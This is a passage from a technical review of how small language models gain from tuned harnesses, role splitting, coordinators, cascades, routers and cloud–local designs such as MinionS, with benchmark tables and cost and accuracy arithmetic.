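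Yang and colleagues measured variety by comparing the order of a frontier model's tool calls across cases. Tuned models had lower final scores on tasks where the order varied more (rank correlation −0.96). That correlation is based on only seven tasks and concerns final scores, not gains. Gemma gained least on the attendance audit, where it already scored 91.7%. A controlled experiment provides better evidence. As Yang and colleagues mixed more kinds of workflow into the attendance and budget tasks, average scores after tuning fell from 89.1% to 68.0%.

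In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that a harness reused a prompt from one of its training tasks on a task it did not suit. They had tuned the harness on three classification tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. One task was to name the criminal charges in a case, which could involve several. The harness chose its prompt by the number and length of the possible labels, so it used the same prompt on a set of banking questions that each needed exactly one label. For a question about a customer in the United States who wanted a new card, the model gave two labels, and the answer was marked wrong.

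The developer can reduce the variety each harness has to handle by writing separate ones for domestic trips, foreign trips and expense claims, with a few lines of code to choose between them. *Turbo Harness* (2026) goes further and trains a model to adapt a shared harness to each case, but that model has 9 billion parameters and would be larger than the travel assistant.

### Do weak or strong models gain more?

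Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models gain more from a tuned harness, whereas Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *EFFGEN* that smaller models gain more. Their framework, EffGen, is the same for every task. It shortens prompts by rule, for example turning "in order to" into "to", splitting long sentences and deleting "please". It also estimates how hard each request is, splits up the hard ones and stores past results. They tested it with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 13 benchmarks, including school mathematics, programming puzzles and factual questions.

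EffGen improved on the bare model by almost the same amount at both ends of the size range. It averaged 47.4% with the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), a gain of 13.2 points, and 71.0% with the largest (32 billion), a gain of 12.7. Its lead over the best alternative shrank from 13.2 points to 6.0 because the best alternative changed. For the smallest model, it was the bare model, since three popular agent frameworks all lowered the score, by 0.7 to 6.5 points. For the largest, it was one of those frameworks, AutoGen.

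Other studies differ on which models gain most from a harness. *StarHarness* (2026) tuned a harness on GPT-5.4 and applied it to other models. On ITBench, a test of IT operations, Qwen3.5-27B gained more than GPT-5.5. Lin and colleagues found that mid-strength models gained most on software tasks, while the weakest and strongest gained little.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring gains in points. A model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, so the share of failures that the harness removes is a useful second measure:

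| Study | Weaker model | Points gained | Failures removed | Stronger model | Points gained | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, seven tasks | Ministral 3 8B | 15.5 | 17% | Gemma 4 26B | 48.8 | 71% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, against the bare model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2 | 20% | Qwen2.5-32B | 12.7 | 30% |
| Lbath and colleagues, SEC-bench | Gemma 4 E4B | 36.1 | 38% | Gemma 4 31B | 32.2 | 59% |
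| *StarHarness*, ITBench | Qwen3.5-27B | 44.4 | 60% | GPT-5.5 | 27.9 | 57% |
| Lin and colleagues, software tasks | Qwen3-32B | 4.4 | 5% | Qwen3-235B | 19.3 | 24% |

By share of failures removed, the stronger model does better in four of the five rows and about equally well in the fifth. The rows can't be averaged because their baselines differ. Srivastava and colleagues' bare models had no tools, so on some benchmarks part of the gain comes from adding a search engine or a program that runs code. Yang and colleagues' models already had tools.

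Tools explain only part of EffGen's gain, however. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 4% alone, 8% with a plain search tool and 40% with EffGen. The framework's descriptions of the tool led the model to write better searches. The scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a sample of only 50 questions, but a 32-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The kind of help also matters. When Srivastava and colleagues removed prompt shortening, the 1.5B model lost 11.2 points and the 32B model lost 2.4. Long prompts hurt small models much more, so shortening them helps small models more. Yang and colleagues' harnesses mostly added written guidance instead, which a weak model may fail to follow.

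Lin and colleagues saw this on SkillsBench, where agents can load written procedures when they need them. Claude Opus 4.6 loaded at least one in 96% of its runs and followed it in 76% of those. Qwen3-32B loaded one in 25% of its runs and followed it in 14% of those. The smallest task-solving model in their study had 32 billion parameters, and smaller ones may load and follow procedures even less often. A developer can avoid the loading problem by having the harness insert the procedure automatically, or by turning the steps into code. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that strong models could build very effective harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini on problems whose steps could become fixed code, but that the gains were smaller on other problems.

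The tasks differ too, since most of EffGen's benchmarks consist of single questions that need few tool calls, while Yang and colleagues' tasks take many dependent steps. On long tasks, a model that can't do one essential step fails however well the harness handles the others. This probably explains Ministral's two zeros. For the stock alerts task, Yang and colleagues suspect that the step the model couldn't do was handling long inputs.

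A model's strength also depends on more than its size. Yang and colleagues compared only three models, from three companies, and Ministral does about twice as much computation per token as Gemma 4 26B. Differences in training may explain part of their result. Srivastava and colleagues, by contrast, varied size within one family. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that more capable frontier models would depend less on the harness, but the data contradicted this. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness.

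EffGen is the most direct evidence for models under 3 billion parameters, and it suggests moderate gains. With the framework, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 47.4%, still below the 58.3% that Qwen2.5-32B reached without it. Yang and colleagues' 84% comes from a model whose total parameter count is almost nine times the limit for "small".

### Cases the model never gets right

Kim and colleagues asked whether tuning the harness lets a model solve new problems or only solve familiar ones more often. On HotpotQA, whose questions require linking two facts, Qwen3-8B in a tuned harness outscored Qwen3-32B in the original one, but its advantage came from the easier questions. Given 128 attempts at each hard question, the 8B model solved 71% of them at least once before tuning and 71% to 73% after, against 78% for the 32B model. Judging by the percentages, there were only 41 hard questions, so the gap is two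 or three questions, but none of the 40 harnesses that tuning produced closed it.

Tuning did make new questions answerable when it gave the model information it had been missing. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The tuned harness searched for George Litto, the name it had found in the first step, and the model answered correctly 122 times.

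Before rewriting a prompt, the developer can run each failed form ten times with the harness unchanged. If the model is sometimes right, clearer steps or a reliable check may make it right more often. If it fails all ten times, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, but rewording the prompt probably won't help, so the developer should first look for a missing fact, tool or search.

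## Dividing the work among several copies of a small model

Even with a tuned harness, a small model may lose track partway through a job or keep repeating the same mistake. The developer can then split the job between several model calls, each with its own instructions and selection of text. Voting also uses several calls, but each one gets the same question.

### Roles and coordinators

One design uses a single model in several roles. For a travel form, the first call might turn the form and the policy paragraph into a short list of facts, the second might decide from that list, and the third might check the decision. Every role uses the same weights, so the device loads the model only once.

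In the other design, a coordinator plans the job and hands parts of it to workers, then combines their replies. The workers can be copies of the coordinator with different tools, or different models. For example, a model trained to call tools could fetch the form for VibeThinker-3B.

Both designs keep each input short. A worker can read five search results and return one sentence, so the coordinator doesn't have to read the results itself. Both can also stop a model from repeating a mistake, because a fresh call contains no failed attempt to copy. But the fresh call needs new information, such as the tool's documentation, or the model will probably make the same mistake again.

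Dividing the work requires handovers, and details can get lost in each one. Suppose the coordinator asks a worker whether the hotel on form 217 costs less per night than the limit, and the worker answers yes. The bill in the worker's input shows the two extra nights, but the question did not cover them, and the coordinator never sees the bill. Three workers that each receive one instruction and return one reply make six handovers. If each handover independently keeps the necessary details 95% of the time, all six do so only 74% of the time.

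A coordinator also has to plan, which small models did badly on AgentFloor. If the developer knows the order of the steps in advance, ordinary code can do the coordinator's job.

### One 8B model in three roles

*Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) tested the first design with Qwen3-8B on the AppWorld benchmark, where the agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated everyday apps, such as email, shopping and payments.

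GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, first sorted the bare model's failures by cause. It attributed 46 of the 163 failed tasks to problems with login details, 43 to poor planning and 29 to wrong arguments. These problems often followed one another in the same task. The bare model called a function without reading its documentation, got an error and guessed at the arguments until the failed attempts filled its context. It then lost the login token it had obtained earlier and spent more steps getting a new one.

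The three roles target this collapse:

- The summariser starts work when the history passes about 6,000 tokens. It condenses the middle part and must copy login tokens and tool results word for word.
- The agent reads the shortened history and writes the next piece of code.
- The corrector revises that code before AppWorld runs it. It sees the code, the documentation of the functions involved and the latest error, but not the history, so it can't pick up the agent's earlier confusion.

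Each step can therefore take three calls instead of one. McClendon and colleagues ran the model at full precision with a 12,000-token context, and in a 4-bit version with 32,000 tokens. The counts below follow from the percentages they report:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Full precision, bare → three roles | 4-bit, bare → three roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 57 | 9 → 15 | 3 → 8 |
| Level 2 | 48 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2 |
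| Level 3 | 63 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| All | 168 | 9 → 15 (5.4% → 8.9%) | 5 → 10 (3.0% → 5.9%) |

At full precision, the net gain is six tasks, all at the easiest level. If the three roles gained six tasks and lost none, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about once in 32 tries. If they gained eight and lost two, it would do so about once in nine.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, ran the frontier model GPT-5.4 in a plain agent loop on the same 168 tasks. It solved 138 (82.1%), and a curated set of written rules raised its score to 88.7%. Without the rules, GPT-5.4 solved 129 more tasks than bare Qwen3-8B. Adding the three roles let Qwen3-8B solve six more, about 5% of that gap. Newer frontier models are probably further ahead. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, because a Qwen3-14B that Alibaba's researchers had trained further for the benchmark scored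 86.9%.

McClendon and colleagues also point out that their system outscored DeepSeek-Coder 33B, an older model with four times the parameters, which got 7.1%. They acknowledge that the difference is not statistically significant. The difference also depends on the harness around the larger model. The *AppWorld Normal* leaderboard lists three entries for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, at 13.1%, 7.1% and 1.8%, and the best of them beats the three-role system.

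The corrector can do harm on long tasks. Because it doesn't see the history, it sometimes made up values for login tokens that the agent had obtained many steps earlier. In the 4-bit version, the corrector alone raised the number of tasks solved from five to eight, and the summariser added two more, but both setups failed the one level-3 task that the bare model had solved.

With all three roles, failures from wrong arguments fell from 29 to 15, while planning failures rose from 43 to 54. McClendon and colleagues attribute this to the model getting past its early mistakes and failing later, on planning. That is plausible, but it relies on GPT-4o's labels, which give one main cause per failure.

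### A checker that can look things up

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the second role a way to gather evidence. Before the agent does anything that changes data, such as placing an order, a checker receives the planned action and the history. The checker can run its own lookups but can't change anything. It then approves or blocks the action. If it blocks the action, it sends the agent evidence or a suggested lookup instead of its opinion.

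On the same 168 AppWorld tasks, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 71.4% to 81.5% and GPT-5-mini's (size not published) from 63.7% to 78.0%. The smallest model tested, Qwen3.5-9B, was run on a benchmark of simulated household chores. The second role only reported the current state before each action, and the number of chores completed rose from 36 to 44 out of 109.

GPT-5-mini's AppWorld score fell to 60.1% when it criticised its own planned actions without looking anything up. Jiang and colleagues often saw the model reject actions because of wrong assumptions about the apps.

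Much of the gain came from instructions rather than from adding a second role. Telling GPT-5-mini to explore the apps first, and to read content instead of guessing it, raised its score from 63.7% to 72.0%, and the checker added another 6 points. On AppWorld's harder test of 417 tasks, the instructions added 18.4 points and the checker added 2.2.

### Two studies of coordinators

Studies of the coordinator design seem to contradict each other. Wang and Brorsson (2026), in *Rethinking Scale*, tested 27 open models with 0.27 to 10.7 billion parameters on 20 financial datasets, with 50 cases from each. They compared the bare model, a single agent with a calculator and two search tools, and a supervisor with three specialists, all running on the same model:

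| | Bare model | One agent with tools | Supervisor and specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that returned a valid answer | 99.7% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| Quality gain over the bare model | 0 | 4.85 | 0.36 |
| Tokens per case | 2,356 | 8,040 | 14,618 |

The quality gain is an average of relative improvements. Going from 2% to 12% counts as a gain of 5, while going from 60% to 66% counts as 0.1, so a few datasets where the bare model scored near zero can account for most of the average. The completion rates are easier to interpret. More than a quarter of the supervisor runs ended without a valid answer, often because the supervisor never passed the task on or the handover failed. The supervisor design did better on bankruptcy prediction for most model sizes, usually by a small margin.

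Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* They wrote in the workshop abstract that teams of small models "consistently outperform" much larger single models, but softened this to "can outperform" in the full paper. Their coordinator, Qwen3-8B, splits a question into parts and sends them to a web searcher, a coder and a file reader. It works from short notes on its plan and the results so far instead of the whole history.

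They tested the team on GAIA (questions that need searches, files and code), MuSiQue (questions that link facts from several documents) and three tests of science and mathematics. In every row below, the main model or coordinator writes a chain of thought:

| Set-up | GAIA | MuSiQue | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024–25 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tools | 8.5 | 6.0 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 1.5 |
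| Qwen3-8B with tools | 21.8 | 13.0 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B team | 23.0 | 14.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B team without the notes | 21.8 | 18.0 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B with tools | 23.0 | 15.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 6.5 |

The team ties with the 32B agent on GAIA, beats it on AIME by six problems out of 60, and is slightly behind on the other three benchmarks, so "matches" would be fairer than "outperforms".

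The single Qwen3-8B with the same tools is the better comparison for a developer who has already chosen the model. On GAIA, it solved 36 of 165 questions and the team solved 38. On MuSiQue, the two differed by two questions out of 200. The team therefore added almost nothing on tasks that depend on tools, which agrees with Wang and Brorsson.

The larger gains, on AIME and GPQA, came with hardly any delegation. The coordinator made no tool calls on AIME and only five on GPQA's 198 questions. Without the notes, both scores fell to about what Qwen3-8B gets with no tools. The benefit therefore probably came from giving the model its own first analysis to work from, which a single model can do without workers. The scores are also noisy, since removing the coder raised the AIME score from 55.0 to 60.0 even though the team had not been using it there.

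### Why the results differ

Żywot and colleagues conclude that the coordinator's capacity matters more than the workers'. Their figures support a narrower claim, that it matters whether the coordinator writes out its reasoning. The 8B team scored 12.7 on GAIA without a chain of thought and 23.0 with one, while a single Qwen3-8B with tools scored 15.2. Replacing the 8B coordinator with a 32B one gave only moderate gains. Once the coordinator reasoned, worker size made almost no difference, with scores of 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 for workers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. But the reasoning coordinator made only about one tool call per question, and every combination failed more than three-quarters of GAIA's questions, so the results are weak evidence of how small workers handle harder subtasks.

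Wang and Brorsson's supervisor had less chance to help. It had to pass the whole task to one specialist, and each specialist had fewer tools than the single agent. The design never split a task, so it added handovers without shortening any agent's work. Most of the models were also older and had no trained reasoning mode, and many had far fewer than 8 billion parameters. Many of the financial tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a headline, take a single step, so the supervisor had nothing to plan.

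The two designs had opposite effects on token use because they handled history differently. Wang and Brorsson's supervisor design used 80% more tokens than the single agent. Żywot and colleagues' team of agents used about 40% fewer than a single reasoning agent, because the single agent reread its entire history at every step, while the team's coordinator reread only its notes. No one has varied the features of these designs one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

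### When to add a second role

A second role is worth trying for faults in the logs that a shorter input or new evidence could fix. If the model loses details in a long history, the harness's code can store them, and a summariser can condense the rest. If it keeps repeating a faulty call, a corrector with the documentation may help. If it acts on guesses, a checker can look up the facts before any action that is hard to undo. Asking the same model to review the same text is unlikely to help, because models tend to approve their own mistakes.

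The developer should compare the new design with a single agent that has the same tools, a chain of thought and clear instructions, because those supplied much of the gain in both Jiang's and Żywot's experiments. The checks on travel forms have a fixed order, so a program can call the model once per check without a coordinator. The harness also needs a fallback for when a handover fails. Wang and Brorsson suggest the bare model, which nearly always returns some answer.

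Almost none of this evidence comes from models under 3 billion parameters. The three-role system ran only on an 8B model, Jiang and colleagues' smallest model had 9 billion, and Żywot and colleagues used their 1.7B model only as a worker. Wang and Brorsson included several models under 3 billion, but their averages combine all model sizes. Their smallest, Gemma 3 270M, failed to run as an agent on most tasks.

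A smaller model might gain more from an isolated corrector, since the models that Gumaan found copying their own failed calls had at most 1.7 billion parameters. But it might also garble a login token while summarising, which would make every later step fail. A developer can easily test for this by giving the summariser 50 real histories and having code check whether each token comes back unchanged.

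## Passing hard work to a larger model

When every copy of a small model fails at the same step, the developer can send the work to a larger model, usually in the cloud. A router chooses between the two models based only on the request. A cascade runs the small model first and passes the request to the large one only if the answer is doubtful. In a division of labour, both models work on the same request. For example, the large model plans what to look for in a long document and the small one reads it.

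The travel assistant, which sends a form to a larger model when the items don't match the total, is a cascade.

### The cost and accuracy of a cascade

Suppose the small model costs 0.02 per request, the large one costs 1, and the cascade escalates 40% of requests. The small model runs on every request and the large one on 40% of them, so the average cost per request is 0.02 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.42.

A cascade might keep 60% of the small model's answers and escalate the other 40% of requests to a large model. If 95% of the kept answers and 90% of the large model's answers are right, overall accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 90% = 93%. If only 80% of the kept answers are right, accuracy falls to 84% at the same cost.

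One small model could produce either result. Suppose it is right on 80% of all requests:

| Doubt signal | Kept answers that are right | Accuracy of the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 80% | 84% |
| Good | 95% | 93% |
| Perfect | 100% | 96% |

With a perfect signal, the developer escalates every request the small model would get wrong, while a useless signal is no better than escalating 40% of requests at random. The table slightly overstates the benefit of good signals, because they send the large model harder requests, and it would probably get fewer than 90% of those right.

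This cascade is cheaper than using the large model alone as long as it escalates fewer than 98% of requests. If the first model cost half as much as the second, the limit would be 50%. Escalated requests also take longer, because the user waits for both models.

### How to tell which answers are doubtful

The best signal is a check by ordinary code, like the one on the form's total, but many answers can't be checked that way.

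One alternative is to use token probabilities. A developer who runs the model locally can read the probability of every token it writes, and a low probability on the digits of an amount suggests that the amount may be wrong. This signal is imperfect. A correct answer may get a low probability because the model splits the probability between several equally good wordings, and a model that has learned a wrong fact may give it a high probability.

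The harness can also run the model several times and escalate if the answers differ. If a model is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and its errors are independent, three runs all give the same answer 52% of the time, and 98.5% of those matching answers are right. But if the model makes the same error on every run, as can happen in voting, the answers match and the cascade keeps the error.

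A trained scorer, like those used with search in the mathematics experiments, can also judge the small model's answer, but a phone may not have enough memory for both.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested this on 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence as a whole number, which Shen divided by 100. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions on which common misconceptions point to wrong answers. The ranking score below is the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

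| Model | ARC, correct | ARC, ranking | TruthfulQA, correct | TruthfulQA, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.52 | 22.4% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.52 | 23.7% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.49 | 42.9% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.53 | 41.6% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.55 | 59.0% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.66 | 78.5% | 0.63 |

For models under 2 billion parameters, stated confidence was almost useless as a sign of whether an answer was right. Every model's median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both tests, however often the model was wrong.

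Calibration, which converts stated confidence into observed accuracy, does not solve this. On ARC, it cut the average gap between Gemma 3 1B's confidence and its accuracy from 69 points to 3. But it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the ranking score stays at 0.52. The developer learns that about a quarter of the answers are right but still can't tell which ones.

Shen also used 200 labelled questions per test to look for a confidence threshold above which the error rate would be under 20%, with 95% certainty. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test had one, and all three involved Qwen2.5 models of 7 or 14 billion parameters. The procedure is strict: with 200 questions and about 20 possible thresholds, a model must get no more than about 12% wrong to qualify. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and Shen did not test token probabilities or agreement, which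 may work better.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for grading students' work, in which a cheap model's stated confidence determined whether the work was passed to a larger model. The cheap models were hosted and of unpublished size. The cascade that started with Claude Haiku matched the large model's grading at 76% lower cost. The one that started with Gemini Lite failed because Gemini Lite's stated confidence was almost always at the maximum.

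Training can also destroy the confidence signal. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model that stated full confidence while failing nearly half the time. A different training method lowered its average confidence to about 0.3, which is too low for its 58% accuracy. The average also doesn't show whether the model was less confident when it was wrong.

Agent systems can use other signals to decide when to escalate. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) escalates a programming task when the first model runs out of time. *AgentRouter* (2026) tested a cascade on the separate steps of 2,400 agent tasks. Each step went first to Llama 3 8B and then to up to three stronger models, ending with GPT-4o, until one was confident enough. The cascade kept 96.8% of GPT-4o's quality at 44.1% lower cost.

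A developer can test any signal on 200 labelled forms by sorting the small model's answers by the signal and keeping the top 60%. If the kept answers are right no more often than the rest, the signal is useless for that job.

### Choosing a model before any answer

A router has less information than a cascade because it has only the request. Early methods from 2023 and 2024 included FrugalGPT, a cascade from cheap to expensive models; Hybrid LLM, which predicted how hard a request was; and RouteLLM, which learned from people's preferences between answers. These methods and their successors have done poorly on newer benchmarks. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that several routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did no better than always using the best single model.

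*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On average, the top five were 0.22 points apart, and one of them looks up similar past requests and uses the model that did best on those. Hybrid LLM came last among the methods that ran on every benchmark, with 66.1% against 77.0% for the best. The best routers were 10 to 30 points below a perfect router, which always picks a model with a right answer if there is one. Tenfold more training data, larger encoders and further training together added 1.24 points on average. The paper attributes the plateau to routers learning which models are good in general rather than which one will get a particular request right. It suggests letting a router see part of a model's attempt, which would make it more like a cascade.

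Commercial routers have the same problem. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranked routers by accuracy and cost on 8,400 questions. GPT-5, which has a built-in router, was more accurate but missed first place because it cost much more than the other routers. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions, comparing each with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 in proportions that cost the same. No router beat the random choice. Microsoft Azure's was 8.4 points behind in its balanced setting, and the worst was 10.5 points behind.

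Much of the loss came from the choice of models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 1.6 points below Claude Opus 5 at 4% of the price, yet many routers spread requests over models that were worse value than either. Even with a router that knew exactly how hard each question was, two well-chosen models always scored within a point of the best set of any size.

Routers also tend to keep the hardest requests on the cheap model. Wang and colleagues explain this with a standard model of test scores, in which the chance of a right answer is σ(θ − d). Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Escalation raises the chance of a right answer by

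gain = σ(θ_large − d) − σ(θ_small − d)

If the large model has ability 2 and the small one 0, the large model has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 1 correctly and the small one 27%, a gain of 46 points. At difficulty 5, the chances are 4.7% and 0.7%, a gain of only 4 points. A router that maximises accuracy per dollar therefore sends moderately hard questions to the large model and leaves the hardest ones to the small one. If the assistant can approve spending, a developer may prefer to send the hardest cases to a person.

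These commercial tests included no model under 3 billion parameters. A model that small fails more often than Gemini 3.7 Flash, which should leave a router more to gain. But when Wang and colleagues used the much weaker gpt-oss-20b as the cheap model, even routing with perfect knowledge of difficulty did worse than random choice at the same cost. The hardest questions tended to have the longest answers, so sending them to Claude Opus 5 used up the budget quickly. When they instead counted every question at each model's average price, routing by difficulty did better than random choice on the easier questions at most budgets.

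A developer with a single product has an advantage over these general routers because the product's code usually shows what kind of request is coming. On AgentFloor, the best small models nearly matched GPT-5 on short chains of tool calls but failed at long planning, so a fixed rule could send the short chains to a small model and the long planning to a larger one.

### Routers in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a router that switched to deeper reasoning when a request seemed to need it, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. On December 11, 2025, it stopped switching automatically to reasoning for users of the free and cheapest paid plans. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on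 Costs* reports that these users then got GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* attributes the change to people expecting fast answers, even when slower ones are better.

All of these models ran in the cloud, so the episode isn't evidence about small models. But it suggests that users may dislike a cascade on a phone, which makes them wait for the small model, the network and then the large model.

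### MinionS: the large model plans and the small one reads

Sending a whole request to the cloud is expensive if it includes a 60,000-token audit, and it also means the document leaves the device. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods that keep the document on the device and have a small local model work with GPT-4o, a frontier model at the time.

In the simpler one, called Minion, GPT-4o receives the question but not the document, so it exchanges messages with the local model, which has the whole text in its input. This cut the cloud bill by a factor of 30 on average but reduced accuracy.

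The second method, MinionS, repeats three steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a short Python function that cuts the document into pieces and pairs each piece with simple instructions, such as finding the total revenue for 2015. A function of under 15 lines can produce hundreds of these jobs.
2. The device runs the function, and the local model does the jobs in parallel. For each one, it either abstains or returns an answer with an explanation and a citation. A program discards the abstentions.
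3. GPT-4o reads the remaining replies and either answers the question or writes more jobs, for example to look more closely at one piece.

This approach could check whether the finance director's remark in the audit's foreword contradicts the last chapter. GPT-4o could have the local model extract the director's statements and the report's recommendations from every piece, then compare them itself.

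Narayan and colleagues tested both methods on questions about company reports (FinanceBench), patient records (LongHealth) and scientific papers (QASPER), with inputs averaging from 54,000 to 143,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over the three:

| Local model | Alone | Minion | MinionS | Recovery, MinionS | Gap closed, MinionS | Cloud cost per question, MinionS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
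| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.8% | – | about 36% | 49.5% | about 47% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.3% | 51.8% | 66.2% | 91% | 88% | $0.052 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 98% | 95% | $0.042 |
| GPT-4o alone | 72.4% | – | – | – | – | $0.233 |

(The paper gives only the recovery for the 1B class. The other two figures in that row follow from it.)

The 3B model recovers most of GPT-4o's accuracy, while the 1B model recovers only half, even with GPT-4o planning every job. The method therefore needs a local model that can do the simple jobs reliably.

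Two of the paper's headline figures need correcting. The paper reports that Minion with the 8B model closes 87% of the quality gap, but 87% is Minion's score as a share of the larger model's (63.0/72.4). It closes 66% of the gap. The paper also reports that a 3B model recovers 93.4% of the larger model's quality at 16.6% of the cost. That is the average for Qwen2.5-3B, but it includes a QASPER result from the 7B version. Llama 3.2 3B recovered 91% at 22% of the cost.

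Accuracy also depends on the planner. When Llama 3.2 3B was the reader, accuracy on LongHealth was 70% with GPT-4o as the planner and 22% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Why short jobs with one instruction help

Narayan and colleagues designed MinionS after testing why Llama 3.2 3B struggled in the chats. They asked it to extract facts from financial documents and varied either the length of the input or the number of parts in the instruction:

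| Input length | Correct | Parts in the instruction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 59% | 1 | 70% |
| 8,000 tokens | 54% | 2 | 40% |
| 16,000 tokens | 50% | 3 | 20% |
| 33,000 tokens | 48% | 4 | 15% |
| 66,000 tokens | 46% | – | – |

The number of parts affected the scores much more than the length did. If the model had an independent 70% chance of getting each part right, it would get two parts right 49% of the time and four parts right 24% of the time. It did worse than that, so combining instructions caused additional errors. The scores are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions per setting and an uncertainty of up to about 9 points, but the drop from 70% to 15% is far larger.

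In the full system, raising the number of tasks per round from 1 to 16 improved accuracy by up to 14 points but doubled GPT-4o's input, and going beyond 16 lowered accuracy. Splitting the document into 5-page pieces instead of 100-page ones improved accuracy by 11.7 points but multiplied GPT-4o's input by 2.4.

### How much of the saving comes from the comparison

The cost comparison favors MinionS because it counts only cloud fees and uses a baseline in which GPT-4o reads everything. The researchers also lengthened two of the three tests by adding the records of ten other patients or ten other papers. A search program could remove much of that text at almost no cost.

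The Minions paper compares MinionS with retrieval on FinanceBench. GPT-4o did better with 50 or more passages from a keyword search than with the full report. Retrieval with a dense search had about the same balance of cost and accuracy as MinionS. Minion's chat was still cheaper than any retrieval setting of equal quality.

MinionS had a clear advantage over retrieval when the task needed the whole text. For summaries of novels, a judge model rated MinionS with Llama 3.2 3B at 3.01 out of 5, GPT-4o alone at 3.06, and the two retrieval systems at 2.48 and 2.38. This fits the earlier distinction between questions that need one passage and those that need nearly every line. In one example, GPT-4o read 11,500 tokens with MinionS instead of 108,185.

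Narayan and colleagues also calculated a limit on the delay. If the local model's replies come to a fraction *a* of the document's length, one round of MinionS takes at most this many times as long as the cloud model alone:

1 + (1 + a) × (F_cloud / F_local) × (L_local × d_local) / (L_cloud × d_cloud)

F is the hardware's computing speed, L is the number of layers in the model, and d is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token. The limit is 4.75 for an 8B model on a powerful desktop graphics card working with a 405B model on an eight-processor server. A phone computes far more slowly than that card, so F_cloud / F_local and the possible delay are much larger.

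### Later systems with newer models

Newer local models can do some jobs without the cloud. *OpenJarvis* (2026) found that local set-ups matched cloud models on four of eight benchmarks and were 3.2 points behind on average, at about 1/800 of the cloud fees, not counting hardware and electricity.

Agents that operate phone apps can pass individual steps to a larger model in the cloud, with mixed results. In *OpenPhone* (2025), the cloud model still did about 65% of the steps and cloud calls fell by only about 10%, which implies that shared tasks took nearly 40% more steps than tasks run entirely in the cloud. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that cut cloud calls by 42.7% and finished over 40% of tasks on the device. When the screen shows something private, such as a password, the system blocks the handover and the local model has to continue alone.

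Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, divided the work of a home automation assistant by type of call. The assistant first sorts requests into four types, then classifies the action, and then either controls a device or plans and writes a small program. The researchers tested each type separately, with the assistant's real prompts and the device lists of a real household and a real office:

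| Model | Sort the request | Classify the action | Control devices | Plan | Write code | All 280 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50% | 71% | 34% | 8% | 24% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61% | 79% | 62% | 30% | 36% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 E2B (5.1B in total) | 83% | 89% | 56% | 46% | 34% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86% | 89% | 96% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
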